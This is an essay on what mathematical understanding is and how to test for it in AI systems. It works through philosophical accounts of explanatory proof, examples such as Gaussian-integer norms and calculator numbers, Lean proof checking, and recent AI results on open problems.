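# Mathematical understanding in AI systems: what it is and how to test for it

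## Correct proofs and understood proofs

*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) provisionally defines mathematical understanding as what people gain from a definition, a proof or a theory beyond the knowledge that certain statements are true. By this definition, a reader can check that a proof is correct, confirming that each step follows from the steps before it, and still not understand it. Mathematicians are familiar with verifying an argument line by line and feeling that they have missed something.

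In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked why so many students fail at mathematics. For a few readers, he wrote, understanding a proof means checking each logical step in turn and finding it correct. Most readers also want to know about the steps "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another" (in the translation that Avigad quotes). If the order looks arbitrary to them, they feel that they have not understood the proof. Poincaré added that students who don't see how the steps connect follow each one for a moment and then forget it, so they are lost when later theorems build on it. He compared a logician who breaks a proof into elementary operations to a naturalist who has studied the elephant only through a microscope.

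### Two proofs of one theorem

The ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus observed that 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². According to Cut the Knot's *Brahmagupta-Fibonacci Identity*, he explained this by noting that 65 is the product of 5 and 13, which are each a sum of two squares (5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2²). In general, if x and y are each a sum of two integer squares, then so is xy. Avigad gives two proofs of this theorem.

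The shorter one is school algebra. Write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and multiply out:

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

Now subtract 2abcd and add it back, which changes nothing, and regroup:

xy = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

That is a sum of two squares. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2 it gives 4² + 7² = 65. Every line is easy to check, but nothing in the proof suggests how anyone would have thought of introducing the term 2abcd.

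The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. Since −i also squares to −1, addition and multiplication cannot tell i and −i apart: swap one for the other throughout a correct calculation and it remains correct. Write α* for the number that results from making this swap in α, so that (a + bi)* = a − bi. Then (αβ)* = α*β* for any α and β. Next define the norm of α as

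N(α) = αα* = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

So a sum of two squares is the same thing as the norm of a Gaussian integer. Norms also multiply, because

N(αβ) = αβ(αβ)* = αβα*β* = αα*ββ* = N(α)N(β)

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i. Their product is 6 + 4i + 3i + 2i² = 4 + 7i, and its norm is 4² + 7² = 65.

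This proof explains facts that look like coincidences in the algebra. The expressions ac − bd and ad + bc are the real and imaginary parts of the product (a + bi)(c + di), so nobody has to guess them. The proof also explains why Diophantus could write 65 as a sum of two squares in two ways. The number 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which has norm 8² + 1².

The second proof also shows a reader how to vary the theorem. Replacing i with the square root of −n in the same argument proves that the product of two numbers of the form a² + nb² also has that form. The theorem fails for sums of three squares, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0², but their product, 15, is not a sum of three squares. The algebra alone gives a reader no particular reason to expect the theorem to hold in one case and fail in the other, while a reader who knows the second proof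 at least knows to look for a number system with a norm of the right form.

What a proof conveys depends partly on the reader. The second proof assumes the reader is comfortable with i, so the first may well be clearer to someone who has never met complex numbers.

### Formal proofs and proof assistants

Both arguments above are informal proofs, the kind mathematicians write in journals and on blackboards. They mix words with symbols, skip steps a competent reader can fill in, and rely on the reader's knowledge of numbers. Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, proposes treating them as arguments that depend on their content as well as their logical form.

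In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof, which is about a century old. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A computer program can check such a sequence because checking depends only on the form of the statements, not on what the symbols mean.

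Philosophers disagree about how informal and formal proofs relate. On the standard view, an informal proof is correct if and only if it warrants the existence of a formal one. Avigad points out that formal proofs can be enormously long and that a single error ruins them, so it is hard to see how anyone could judge from a few pages of prose that one exists. His answer is that people gain their confidence by understanding the argument, not by checking it formally. If he is right, understanding is part of how human readers check proofs, and only a machine can check a proof without understanding it.

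Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, attack the standard view more directly, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want proofs to do. They grant that good informal proofs can generally be turned into formal ones, but argue that this is because logicians built formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. Their claim that correctness is unnecessary is the contentious one, and rests on cases where faulty proofs were exceptionally valuable. The claim that it is insufficient needs much less defense, since they expect many supporters of the standard view to agree that producing correct proofs is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics.

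A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, the most widely used one, a user first writes the theorem in a formal language and then proves it with commands called tactics. Each tactic produces a piece of fully explicit proof, called a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks these terms. Tactics can therefore be complicated or even faulty without making the result unreliable, because the kernel will reject a bad term. Rocq, another proof assistant, has the same design. Its manual uses the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the principle that the part people must trust should be small and separate from the rest.

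Lean proves the theorem about sums of squares in one line, using a tactic named "ring" that handles routine algebra. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, states the theorem for any commutative ring (roughly, any system with well-behaved addition and multiplication). A comment beside the theorem in mathlib's *algebra.group_power.identities* notes that the choice of signs matches the multiplication of complex numbers. This is the idea behind the second proof, but the comment is only for human readers and is not part of what Lean's kernel checks.

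A successful check also doesn't show that the formal statement means what people think it means, since Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the statement's meaning as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For the riskiest cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem in a trusted file. Software then builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it, if possible also with an independently written checker, and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. A person still has to read that statement and its definitions.

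Lean also does not test whether a theorem is worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 + 18 = 35, which no journal would publish even though Lean will certify it.

### What AI systems can prove

A model is either a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, or a system built on one. Models write informal proofs in prose and formal proofs in Lean. Proof assistants also help train models, because the kernel's check gives a clear signal of success. Avigad describes how Google DeepMind used this signal to train AlphaProof, an early system for competition problems, without a person grading each attempt.

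As of December 2026, models can solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about the middle of May 2026. That month an OpenAI model disproved the 80-year-old Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an external force acts on the fluid, and in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that they can break down without one. Later that month Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean that no person has read. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015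 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Typically, a mathematician frames the problem and guides the work, while many copies of a model propose strategies, split the problem into smaller claims and try to prove them in parallel.

### Three questions about understanding

Discussions of these results often conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same theorem: whether the system understands the mathematics, whether its proof helps a reader understand the mathematics, and whether any person understands the result.

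An illuminating proof is weak evidence that its source understands the theorem. If a model prints the proof by Gaussian integers, a reader who knows complex numbers will learn from it why the theorem holds, but the reader could learn the same from a textbook, which has no understanding. The model may have reproduced a page from its training data. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) argues more generally that AI lets people produce correct work without the process that normally generates understanding, and that the product may look just like the work of someone who understands.

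A proof that teaches readers very little also doesn't show that the system that wrote it lacks understanding. The system could in principle have found a good organizing idea and still output thousands of lines of low-level Lean, because its training rewarded proofs that the kernel accepts.

Whether any person understands the result is a fact about people, and it can change while the system and its proof stay the same. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier–Stokes result, distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs too large and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

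People may later read a proof that no one has read yet. They can also come to understand its theorem through a different proof that someone finds after learning the theorem is true.

Some familiar complaints about AI-written proofs are about the proofs or the people reading them, and leave open whether the model understands the mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says that good proofs do more than validate statements, since they reveal connections and lead to further discoveries. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) calls establishing a result and understanding why it holds "distinct achievements", and is concerned with what people can assess and explain. Both points can be right about a proof known to be correct even though no one can yet say why it works, whether or not the model that wrote it understands anything. Evidence about the model's understanding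 has to come from what it can do with the mathematics, or from what happens inside it.

### What there is to understand

"Understanding the mathematics" is also vague about what is being understood. Avigad lists definitions, theorems, proofs, problems, conjectures, examples, theories and diagrams, as well as more elusive things such as methods, ideas and strategies. Four of these matter most for testing, and the theorem about sums of squares provides an example of each.

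| Object | Example | A task that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statement | The product of two sums of two squares is a sum of two squares | Tell the theorem from its converse, which is false: 9 = 3² + 0² is 3 × 3, and 3 is not a sum of two squares |
| A proof | The argument through norms | Find where it needs (αβ)* = α*β*, and adapt it to a² + 2b² |
| A concept | Gaussian integer | Find all eight Gaussian integers of norm 5, and explain why none has norm 3 |
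| A theory | The arithmetic of Gaussian integers | Explain why 5 now factors, as (2 + i)(2 − i), while 3 does not |

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Mathematicians have understood the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century without having a proof. A student can follow the argument through norms but be unable to say anything about how 3 factors. The "ring" tactic produces a kernel-accepted proof of the theorem but can do none of the tasks in the table.

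Concepts are the hardest of the four to test, because understanding a concept is different from knowing its definition. Avigad notes that a student can master the idea of a cardinal number (the size of a collection) without the set-theoretic definition, and that someone can know the definition of a group, a basic structure in algebra, without understanding the concept. Understanding also comes in degrees, even when the concept is sharply defined. A number theorist understands Gaussian integers much more deeply than a student does, but a single question that both answer correctly will not reveal the difference.

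## The view that understanding is grasp of an explanation

On one family of philosophical views, to understand a theorem is to grasp an explanation of why it is true. A correct proof may or may not provide such an explanation. For example, a reader who compares the two proofs about sums of two squares may well feel that only the one with Gaussian integers explains why the theorem is true.

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Lange (2016) traces the distinction to ancient Greek mathematicians. He also quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complain that a proof by contradiction forces readers to accept that something is true without showing them why.

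Here, "explanation" means the reason a theorem is true. A teacher who explains how to multiply matrices is not giving an explanation in this sense, and neither is a historian who explains why Euler trusted a formula. Lange compares proofs of the same theorem from the same axioms. If only one of them explains the theorem, the difference must lie in how it derives the theorem from the axioms.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any such difference. Resnik and Kushner argued in 1987 that to call a proof explanatory is only to say that it is the kind of proof some audience wants. They added that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining anything. Hafner and Mancosu (2005), in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*, reply to this last claim by citing several research papers in which mathematicians set out to explain a puzzling resemblance or pattern. Mejía Ramos, Evans and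 colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, report an earlier search of research papers from 2009, which found that mathematicians used explanatory language about half as often as physicists did.

### Calculator numbers

Lange's favorite example needs only arithmetic. A calculator has the digits 7, 8, 9 on its top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Typing any row, column or main diagonal in either direction, then typing it again in reverse, produces a "calculator number", such as 123321 from the bottom row, 741147 from the left column or 951159 from a diagonal. The eight lines and two directions give sixteen calculator numbers, all divisible by 37.

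Anyone can prove this by doing sixteen divisions. The result is then certain, but it still looks like a coincidence. The other proof starts from the fact that the digits along any line are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The calculator number is therefore

100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

Collecting the terms in a and the terms in d gives

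111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d)

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. For 123321, a and d are both 1, and 1221 × 101 is indeed 123321. For 951159, a is 9 and d is −4, and the formula gives 1221 × 779.

This derivation replaces sixteen separate facts with one reason. Unlike the divisions, it also shows that the keypad matters only as a source of evenly spaced digits. The keys 1, 3 and 5 don't lie on a line, but 37 still divides 135531. The derivation also shows that if the spacing is uneven, division by 37 leaves a remainder, which is 27 for 124421. Philosophers mostly agree that the derivation explains the result and that the sixteen divisions do not, but they disagree about why.

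### Dependence on a characterizing property

The modern debate began with a 1978 paper by the philosopher Mark Steiner. He started from the idea that we explain a thing's behavior by deducing it from the thing's essence. Essences are awkward in mathematics, where every truth is usually taken to be necessary, so Steiner used "characterizing properties" instead. A characterizing property picks out one object or structure from a family of similar ones. For Steiner, an explanatory proof refers to a characterizing property of something in the theorem and shows clearly that the result depends on that property. If we substitute another member of the family, the theorem should fail, and we should be able to see which theorem takes its place.

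One of Steiner's examples is a proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, so that a² = 2b². Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. Squaring a number doubles the exponent of each prime, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² and in b². It therefore appears an odd number of times in 2b², so a² and 2b² cannot be equal. The same argument, applied to the exponent of 3, proves that √3 is irrational. It does not produce a contradiction for √4, because 2 appears an even number of times in 4b². This is the correct result, since √4 is 2. Steiner did not count the better-known proof as explanatory. That proof assumes that a/b is in lowest terms and derives a contradiction from that.

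The calculator numbers fit his account well. Take four evenly spaced digits instead of three, and write them forwards and then backwards. The same algebra gives

11111111a + 1233210d = 1111(10001a + 1110d)

so the guaranteed factor is now 1111, which is 11 × 101, and 37 drops out. (Dividing 12344321 by 37 leaves 11.) A reader who has followed the derivation for three digits can work this out unaided, whereas the sixteen divisions give no hint of it.

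Resnik and Kushner gave counterexamples to Steiner's account. One is the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere between. They could not see how anyone might understand this proof and still ask why the theorem is true. Yet the proof cannot be varied as Steiner requires, because it fails when the real numbers are replaced with the rational numbers, and no related theorem results. They made a similar point about Leon Henkin's proof of the completeness of first-order logic. They also produced a proof that meets Steiner's conditions but that Steiner did not accept as explanatory.

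Hafner and Mancosu reply that Resnik and Kushner offer little beyond their own impressions to show that the proofs in question explain anything. A serious counterexample, they argue, should come from mathematicians who found some fact puzzling and put forward a proof to explain it. This reply weakens Resnik and Kushner's objection to Steiner, but Hafner and Mancosu then present a counterexample of the kind they call for, from Alfred Pringsheim's work on the convergence of infinite series.

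Another problem is that Steiner never defined "family". Calculator numbers belong both to a family of numbers built from evenly spaced digits and to the family of numbers typed on keypads, but only variation within the first family produces anything interesting. Someone has to know which family is relevant before applying the test, which may already require most of the understanding the account is meant to describe.

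### Unification

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Philip Kitcher takes explanation to be unification, in mathematics as in science, so a proof's explanatory power comes from outside the individual proof. As Lange summarizes the account, an argument explains a fact if it follows a pattern that belongs to the best available collection of patterns, which Kitcher calls the "explanatory store". The best collection yields the most facts from the fewest patterns, while placing the tightest constraints on the arguments that follow them. Without these constraints, a pattern as loose as "any valid argument" would cover every fact but would not explain them.

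Some episodes in the history of mathematics make this view attractive. By the 1760s mathematicians had several methods for solving cubic and quartic equations, from Cardano, Tschirnhaus, Euler and others, and each looked like a separate trick. Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked why they all worked. In a memoir of 1770–71 he showed that they all rest on a single principle, so their success no longer looked like luck.

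Hafner and Mancosu object mainly to Kitcher's method. He fixes in advance what all explanations must have in common, so he has to discount any proof that doesn't unify, even one that working mathematicians regard as explanatory. Hafner and Mancosu expect mathematical explanations to be too varied to fit any single criterion, and prefer to collect examples from practice before theorizing.

Lange gives an example that supports the same conclusion. If we mark two points on each slanted side of an isosceles trapezoid, at matching heights, and join each upper point to the lower point on the other side, the two crossing segments have equal length. One can prove this by giving every point coordinates and calculating. This technique works for a vast range of geometrical theorems, so there is a strong case for including it in the explanatory store. But the calculation makes no special use of the trapezoid's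 symmetry. Folding the figure along its line of symmetry lays one segment on top of the other, which readily shows why they are equal.

Kitcher could answer that "introduce coordinates and calculate" puts very few constraints on what the steps of a proof look like, so the pattern might score badly on stringency despite its wide coverage. This may be right, but Kitcher doesn't specify how much coverage a given gain in stringency is worth, so his account gives no definite verdict on the trapezoid. Lange also objects that people recognize the folding proof as explanatory by looking at that proof, without surveying what else they could prove in the same way.

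### The feature of the result that strikes people

Lange's own account begins with what makes someone ask "why?" His best illustration is a competition problem that the mathematician Paul Zeitz discusses. A computer picks a number p uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Someone then makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and flips it 2,000 times. What is the probability of exactly 1,000 heads?

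The answer is 1/2001, and it is the same for any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. A direct proof writes the chance of r heads in n flips as an integral over all possible values of p,

C(n, r) ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to arrange r heads among n flips. Repeated integration by parts then turns this into 1/(n + 1). Everything involving r cancels at the last moment, and Zeitz complains that the answer appears as if by magic.

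His other proof uses no integrals. The computer simulates each flip by picking another random number and counting it as heads if it is less than p, which happens with probability p. It has then picked n + 1 numbers, p for the coin and n for the flips, and the number of heads is how many of them are less than p. Since all the numbers were picked in the same way, p is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. So every number of heads from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

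The result is strikingly symmetric, because every outcome is equally likely. Zeitz's second proof uses a symmetry of the same kind in the setup, and the integral does not. Lange concludes from this and similar cases that a proof explains a result when it uses a feature of the problem that is of the same kind as the result's striking feature. That feature can also be unity or simplicity. The calculator numbers are an example of unity, because all sixteen share a factor, and the derivation shows that this factor results from a spacing they also share. On simplicity, Lange quotes Poincaré, who thought that when a long calculation ends in a simple result, mathematicians are not satisfied until they see how they could have foreseen at least its main traits.

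Lange's account has the unusual consequence that some true statements have no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, with the block 1828 appearing twice in a row. Mathematicians can derive these digits from the series for e, but they regard the repetition as a coincidence because nothing in the series resembles a repeated block. Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for an explanation as well as a proof when no feature of a result stands out. His example is the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3, which equals 4.

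His treatment of mathematical induction is more contentious. An inductive proof establishes a claim for the first case and then shows that if the claim holds in one case, it holds in the next. Consider the fact that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers. A direct proof observes that at least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. An inductive proof begins with 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 and then shows that each product exceeds the one before by a multiple of 6:

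n(n + 1)(n + 2) − (n − 1)n(n + 1) = 3n(n + 1)

The right-hand side is a multiple of 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. Lange argues that the inductive proof does not explain the result, at least for someone struck by the fact that the result covers every triple, because the proof treats the first triple differently from the rest.

Steiner also thought that inductive proofs generally fail to explain, but because they usually can't be varied. Lange points out that this one can be varied to cover four consecutive numbers. Each product then exceeds the one before by 4n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is a multiple of 4 × 6, so 24 divides them all. The inductive proof therefore looks explanatory by Steiner's standard, and Lange counts this against the standard.

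A defender of induction could answer that the inductive step does find something common to all the triples, namely that neighboring products always differ by a multiple of 6. Lange partly concedes this, writing that the proof fails only "by a whisker" and placing it between a full explanation and none. Since he allows degrees of explanation, the remaining question is how much one special case should reduce a proof's explanatory value, and it isn't clear that his account can answer it.

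### Explanation defined by understanding

Steiner, Kitcher and Lange each define explanation in terms of proofs and results, and treat understanding as a consequence of grasping an explanation. In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* (2024), D'Alessandro and Lehet instead define an explanation as whatever produces the right sort of understanding. This noetic definition covers diagrams and theorems as easily as proofs, and it links explanation to understanding by definition. However, it is hard to specify which sort of understanding is the right one.

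An earlier noetic account, by Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos, used the psychological concept of a schema, an organized body of knowledge in long-term memory, such as a chess player's knowledge of an opening. On their account, a proof explains by helping readers build good schemas. D'Alessandro and Lehet argue that rich, well-organized knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Someone who has read the derivation for calculator numbers knows why 37 divides them but knows almost nothing else about them. Conversely, graph theorists had a century of sophisticated knowledge by 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colors are enough for any map, yet specialists still say they don't know why.

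D'Alessandro and Lehet propose instead that a piece of mathematics explains when it meets an "explanatory objective", a demand for a particular kind of insight. They sort these objectives into four overlapping families: people may want to connect a result with other subjects, find a clear and compelling reason for it, learn what it depends on, or see why a surprising fact was to be expected. Kitcher's unification account belongs to the first family, Lange's account to the last, and Steiner's to several. On this view, the earlier theories describe different routes to understanding, and each is wrong only in being presented as a complete account. The proof of the four-color theorem meets none of these objectives, which would explain why mathematicians find it so unsatisfying.

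D'Alessandro and Lehet use this to challenge Lange. Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem relating pairs of prime numbers, because he thought it deep and mysterious. They argue that he was looking for an explanation but had no particular feature in mind, such as a symmetry, for the proof to match. In other cases, people realize that a fact needed explaining only once they have the explanation. If a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors, and for centuries nobody thought that this needed explaining. Then algebraists found number systems where the corresponding statement fails, and traced its truth for whole numbers to the fact that each factors into primes in only one way. Lange has a partial reply to this last example, because he allows that a feature can become striking only after someone has read a proof, but the case of Gauss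 is harder for him to answer.

A common worry about noetic accounts is that they make explanation subjective, since the same proof may enlighten one reader and baffle another. D'Alessandro and Lehet answer that people's minds are similar enough for the same things to enlighten most of them, and that whether a proof meets a given objective is a matter of fact. A reader can mistakenly believe that a proof meets an objective, or mistakenly believe that it does not.

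The account may also be circular. If understanding is the grasp of an explanation, and an explanation is whatever produces understanding, neither definition clarifies the other. The list of objectives avoids this problem, since one can check whether a proof reveals what a theorem depends on without first deciding whether anyone understands it. But D'Alessandro and Lehet say that the list may be incomplete and that its objectives share no single unifying feature. The account is therefore more useful for organizing clear cases than for deciding disputed ones.

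### Whether mathematicians agree

All of these philosophers rely on judgments about which proofs are explanatory. If mathematicians disagreed widely in those judgments, a theory would have little to capture, and early evidence suggested that they might disagree. In 2016 Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how well each of 20 adjectives described one proof, and found no sign of strong agreement. However, "explanatory" was not among the adjectives, and people are often poor at rating a single item on an absolute scale.

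Mejía Ramos and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons. They took nine proofs of one simple fact, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2 then x is 1 or 4. They showed these in random pairs to 16 research mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University. Each participant made 20 choices, for 760 in all, about which proof better explained why the statement holds. The instructions told them not to think about how a particular audience might receive it. A standard statistical model then gave each proof a score β, such that the probability of choosing proof i over proof j is

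e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

| Proof | Method | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary | Short algebraic argument in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | The algebra of the elementary proof, with every step listed | −0.18 |
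| Taylor series | Expands the polynomial as a series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds the roots approximately by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves, used each half's choices to score the proofs, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.909, and those from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.957.

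These figures show that two groups of mathematicians will produce nearly the same ranking, but not that any two individuals will agree about a given pair. By the formula above, mathematicians would judge the elementary proof more explanatory than the one-line proof only about 57% of the time. The proofs were also very simple, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement about harder or more specialized ones. Even so, the result counts against the view that judgments of explanatory value are arbitrary. It may also count against Lange's view, because the mathematicians had no trouble comparing explanations of this cubic equation's solutions, although nothing about the equation seems especially striking.

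The most informative comparison is between the elementary and two-column proofs. They contain the same mathematical argument, but judging by the scores, mathematicians would prefer the elementary version about 85% of the time. If explanatory power depended only on the mathematical reasons in a proof, as Steiner holds, the two should have scored about the same. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column proof hinders expert readers. D'Alessandro and Lehet think the result supports their own account if, as they hypothesize, people with no special purpose in mind favor proofs that are clear and easy to take in.

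The proof by contradiction did much better than one would expect from the *Port-Royal Logic*, and the visual proof much worse than one would expect from its reputation in the philosophical literature. There was only one example of each type, so neither finding is strong evidence about visual proofs or proofs by contradiction in general.

Some of these preferences do not depend on mathematical training. Johnson, Johnston and colleagues found that ordinary people also have views about the order of explanation in arithmetic. They prefer "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 × 3 = 9" to the reverse.

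### What the view requires of an AI system

On this view, proving a theorem, even one as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, does not show that a model understands why the theorem is true. Extensive relevant knowledge is not enough either. If D'Alessandro and Lehet are right about the four-color theorem, graph theorists know a great deal about it but not why it is true, and a model that had absorbed everything ever written about a subject could be in the same position.

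Producing an explanatory proof is not enough either, since the model may have copied it. D'Alessandro and Lehet add that, to gain understanding, one must recognize that the explanation is correct and provides the kind of insight one was looking for. For the calculator numbers, a model should be able to identify the even spacing of the digits as the reason and dismiss the keypad as incidental. It should also be able to say why the derivation is a better answer than sixteen divisions.

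The accounts suggest different follow-up questions. Steiner's suggests asking about variations, such as uneven spacing or a fourth digit. Kitcher's suggests asking the model for other theorems that can be proved by the same pattern of argument, and Lange's suggests asking what is striking about the result and where the proof uses a similar feature. If Lange is right that some facts have no explanation, the questioner should also ask about a few of those. For example, if asked why 1828 appears twice in the digits of e, a model that understands the matter should answer that there is no particular reason, while one that has only learned what explanations sound like may invent one.

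A model whose sense of what needs explaining differs from ours is harder to judge. Lange considers extraterrestrials who find different features of theorems striking, and accepts that they would be right to count different proofs as explanatory. He would hesitate to call what they do mathematics only if they never cared about symmetry, unity or simplicity. D'Alessandro and Lehet hold that the same proofs enlighten most people because human minds are similar, but a neural network may not resemble a human mind. So a model that ranks the nine proofs of the cubic differently from the mathematicians in Auckland and Rutgers might lack understanding, or it might process long lists of steps as easily as prose.

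These accounts also describe explanations much more fully than they describe what it is to grasp one. D'Alessandro and Lehet decline to assume that understanding consists in abilities. But every question a tester could ask a model about calculator numbers requires it to do something with the explanation. If that is the only evidence available, it raises the question of whether understanding is anything more than the ability to do such things.

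## The view that understanding is a set of abilities

Avigad argues that a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe abilities. In his account, a reasoner moves toward a goal through a series of epistemic states, each of which is roughly what the reasoner has to work with at that moment. Each step changes the state, for example by introducing an object, recalling a definition or drawing a conclusion. Many steps are usually possible, so the number of possible routes grows very quickly as proofs get longer, but few of the steps help reach the goal. Knowledge is the stock of definitions, theorems and proofs that the reasoner has at any one time, and understanding is what lets the reasoner use it to reach the goal without getting lost.

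Suppose two students know the same facts, including the proof about sums of two squares that uses Gaussian integers, but only one can adapt the proof to numbers of the form a² + 2b². That student can do more with the facts they share.

Avigad once described understanding as a collection of methods, written out much as a programmer might sketch an algorithm. He came to think this was too fine-grained. Sometimes a person can settle a question in number theory just by recognizing it as a case of a general theorem in algebra, and how they recognize it doesn't matter. He therefore describes understanding as a set of abilities instead. Some abilities depend on others. For example, adding long numbers depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of place value.

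### What it is to understand groups

Avigad's main example is the concept of a group. A group is a collection of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them. One element, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, three rotations (counting the one that leaves the triangle alone) and three reflections, form a group in which we combine two symmetries by performing one after the other.

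Avigad thinks that when we say someone understands groups, we mean that they can state this definition and also recognize and invent examples, tell different types of group apart, apply theorems about them, and so on. In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) quote a more demanding list from one of Avigad's earlier papers, in which a friend named Paolo can also find every subgroup of the integers, list all the groups with fewer than 12 elements and solve all the exercises in an elementary textbook.

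On this view, understanding a concept means having a set of abilities, and no official list determines which ones. Avigad accepts that this makes concepts vague and dependent on context, because our ordinary talk about them is vague in the same way. An expert and a student can both understand groups but have different abilities. So the question "Does this model understand groups?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the abilities in question, and two people who agree about everything the model can do could still answer it differently.

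### Why the implementation doesn't matter

Avigad sets aside the question of how a brain or a machine produces these abilities, as his work on Euclid illustrates. At one point in the *Elements*, Euclid concludes that one angle is larger than another because the diagram shows the second lying inside the first. No axiom or earlier proposition justifies the step. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma worked out which inferences of this kind Euclid's practice allows. Roughly, they rely on facts such as which side of a line a point is on, not on exact lengths or angles. The three did not try to explain how people see such facts in a diagram. Cognitive scientists can take up that question, and AI researchers can use the same description of Euclid's practice to train systems to write Euclidean proofs.

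We can therefore ask which of the relevant abilities a student, a search algorithm, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians has. When number theorists say that Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function advanced their understanding of prime numbers, they can point to what it later enabled, including the proofs of the prime number theorem in 1896. Being a neural network, or having learned by predicting text, counts neither for nor against a model's understanding.

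### Reconstructing the plan of a proof

In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) work out one case, understanding a proof, in much more detail. They hold that someone understands a proof if and only if that person has been able to rationally reconstruct its plan.

Hamami and Morris adapt their notion of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan ordinary activities. A plan in this sense is a tree of intentions, with the intention to prove the theorem at its root. The author replaces each intention with more specific ones until every remaining intention is to draw a single inference. A reader has to recover this tree, and so see what each step is for (the tracking condition). The reader also has to reproduce, by their own reasoning, the decisions that led from each intention to the ones below it (the rationality condition).

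Their simplest example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some integer k, and

n² + 3n = 4k² + 6k = 2(2k² + 3k)

If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and

n² + 3n = 4k² + 10k + 4 = 2(2k² + 5k + 2)

Both results are even. The top of the tree looks like this:

- Show that n² + 3n is even for every integer n.
  - Show it for even n.
  - Show it for odd n.
  - Infer it for every n.

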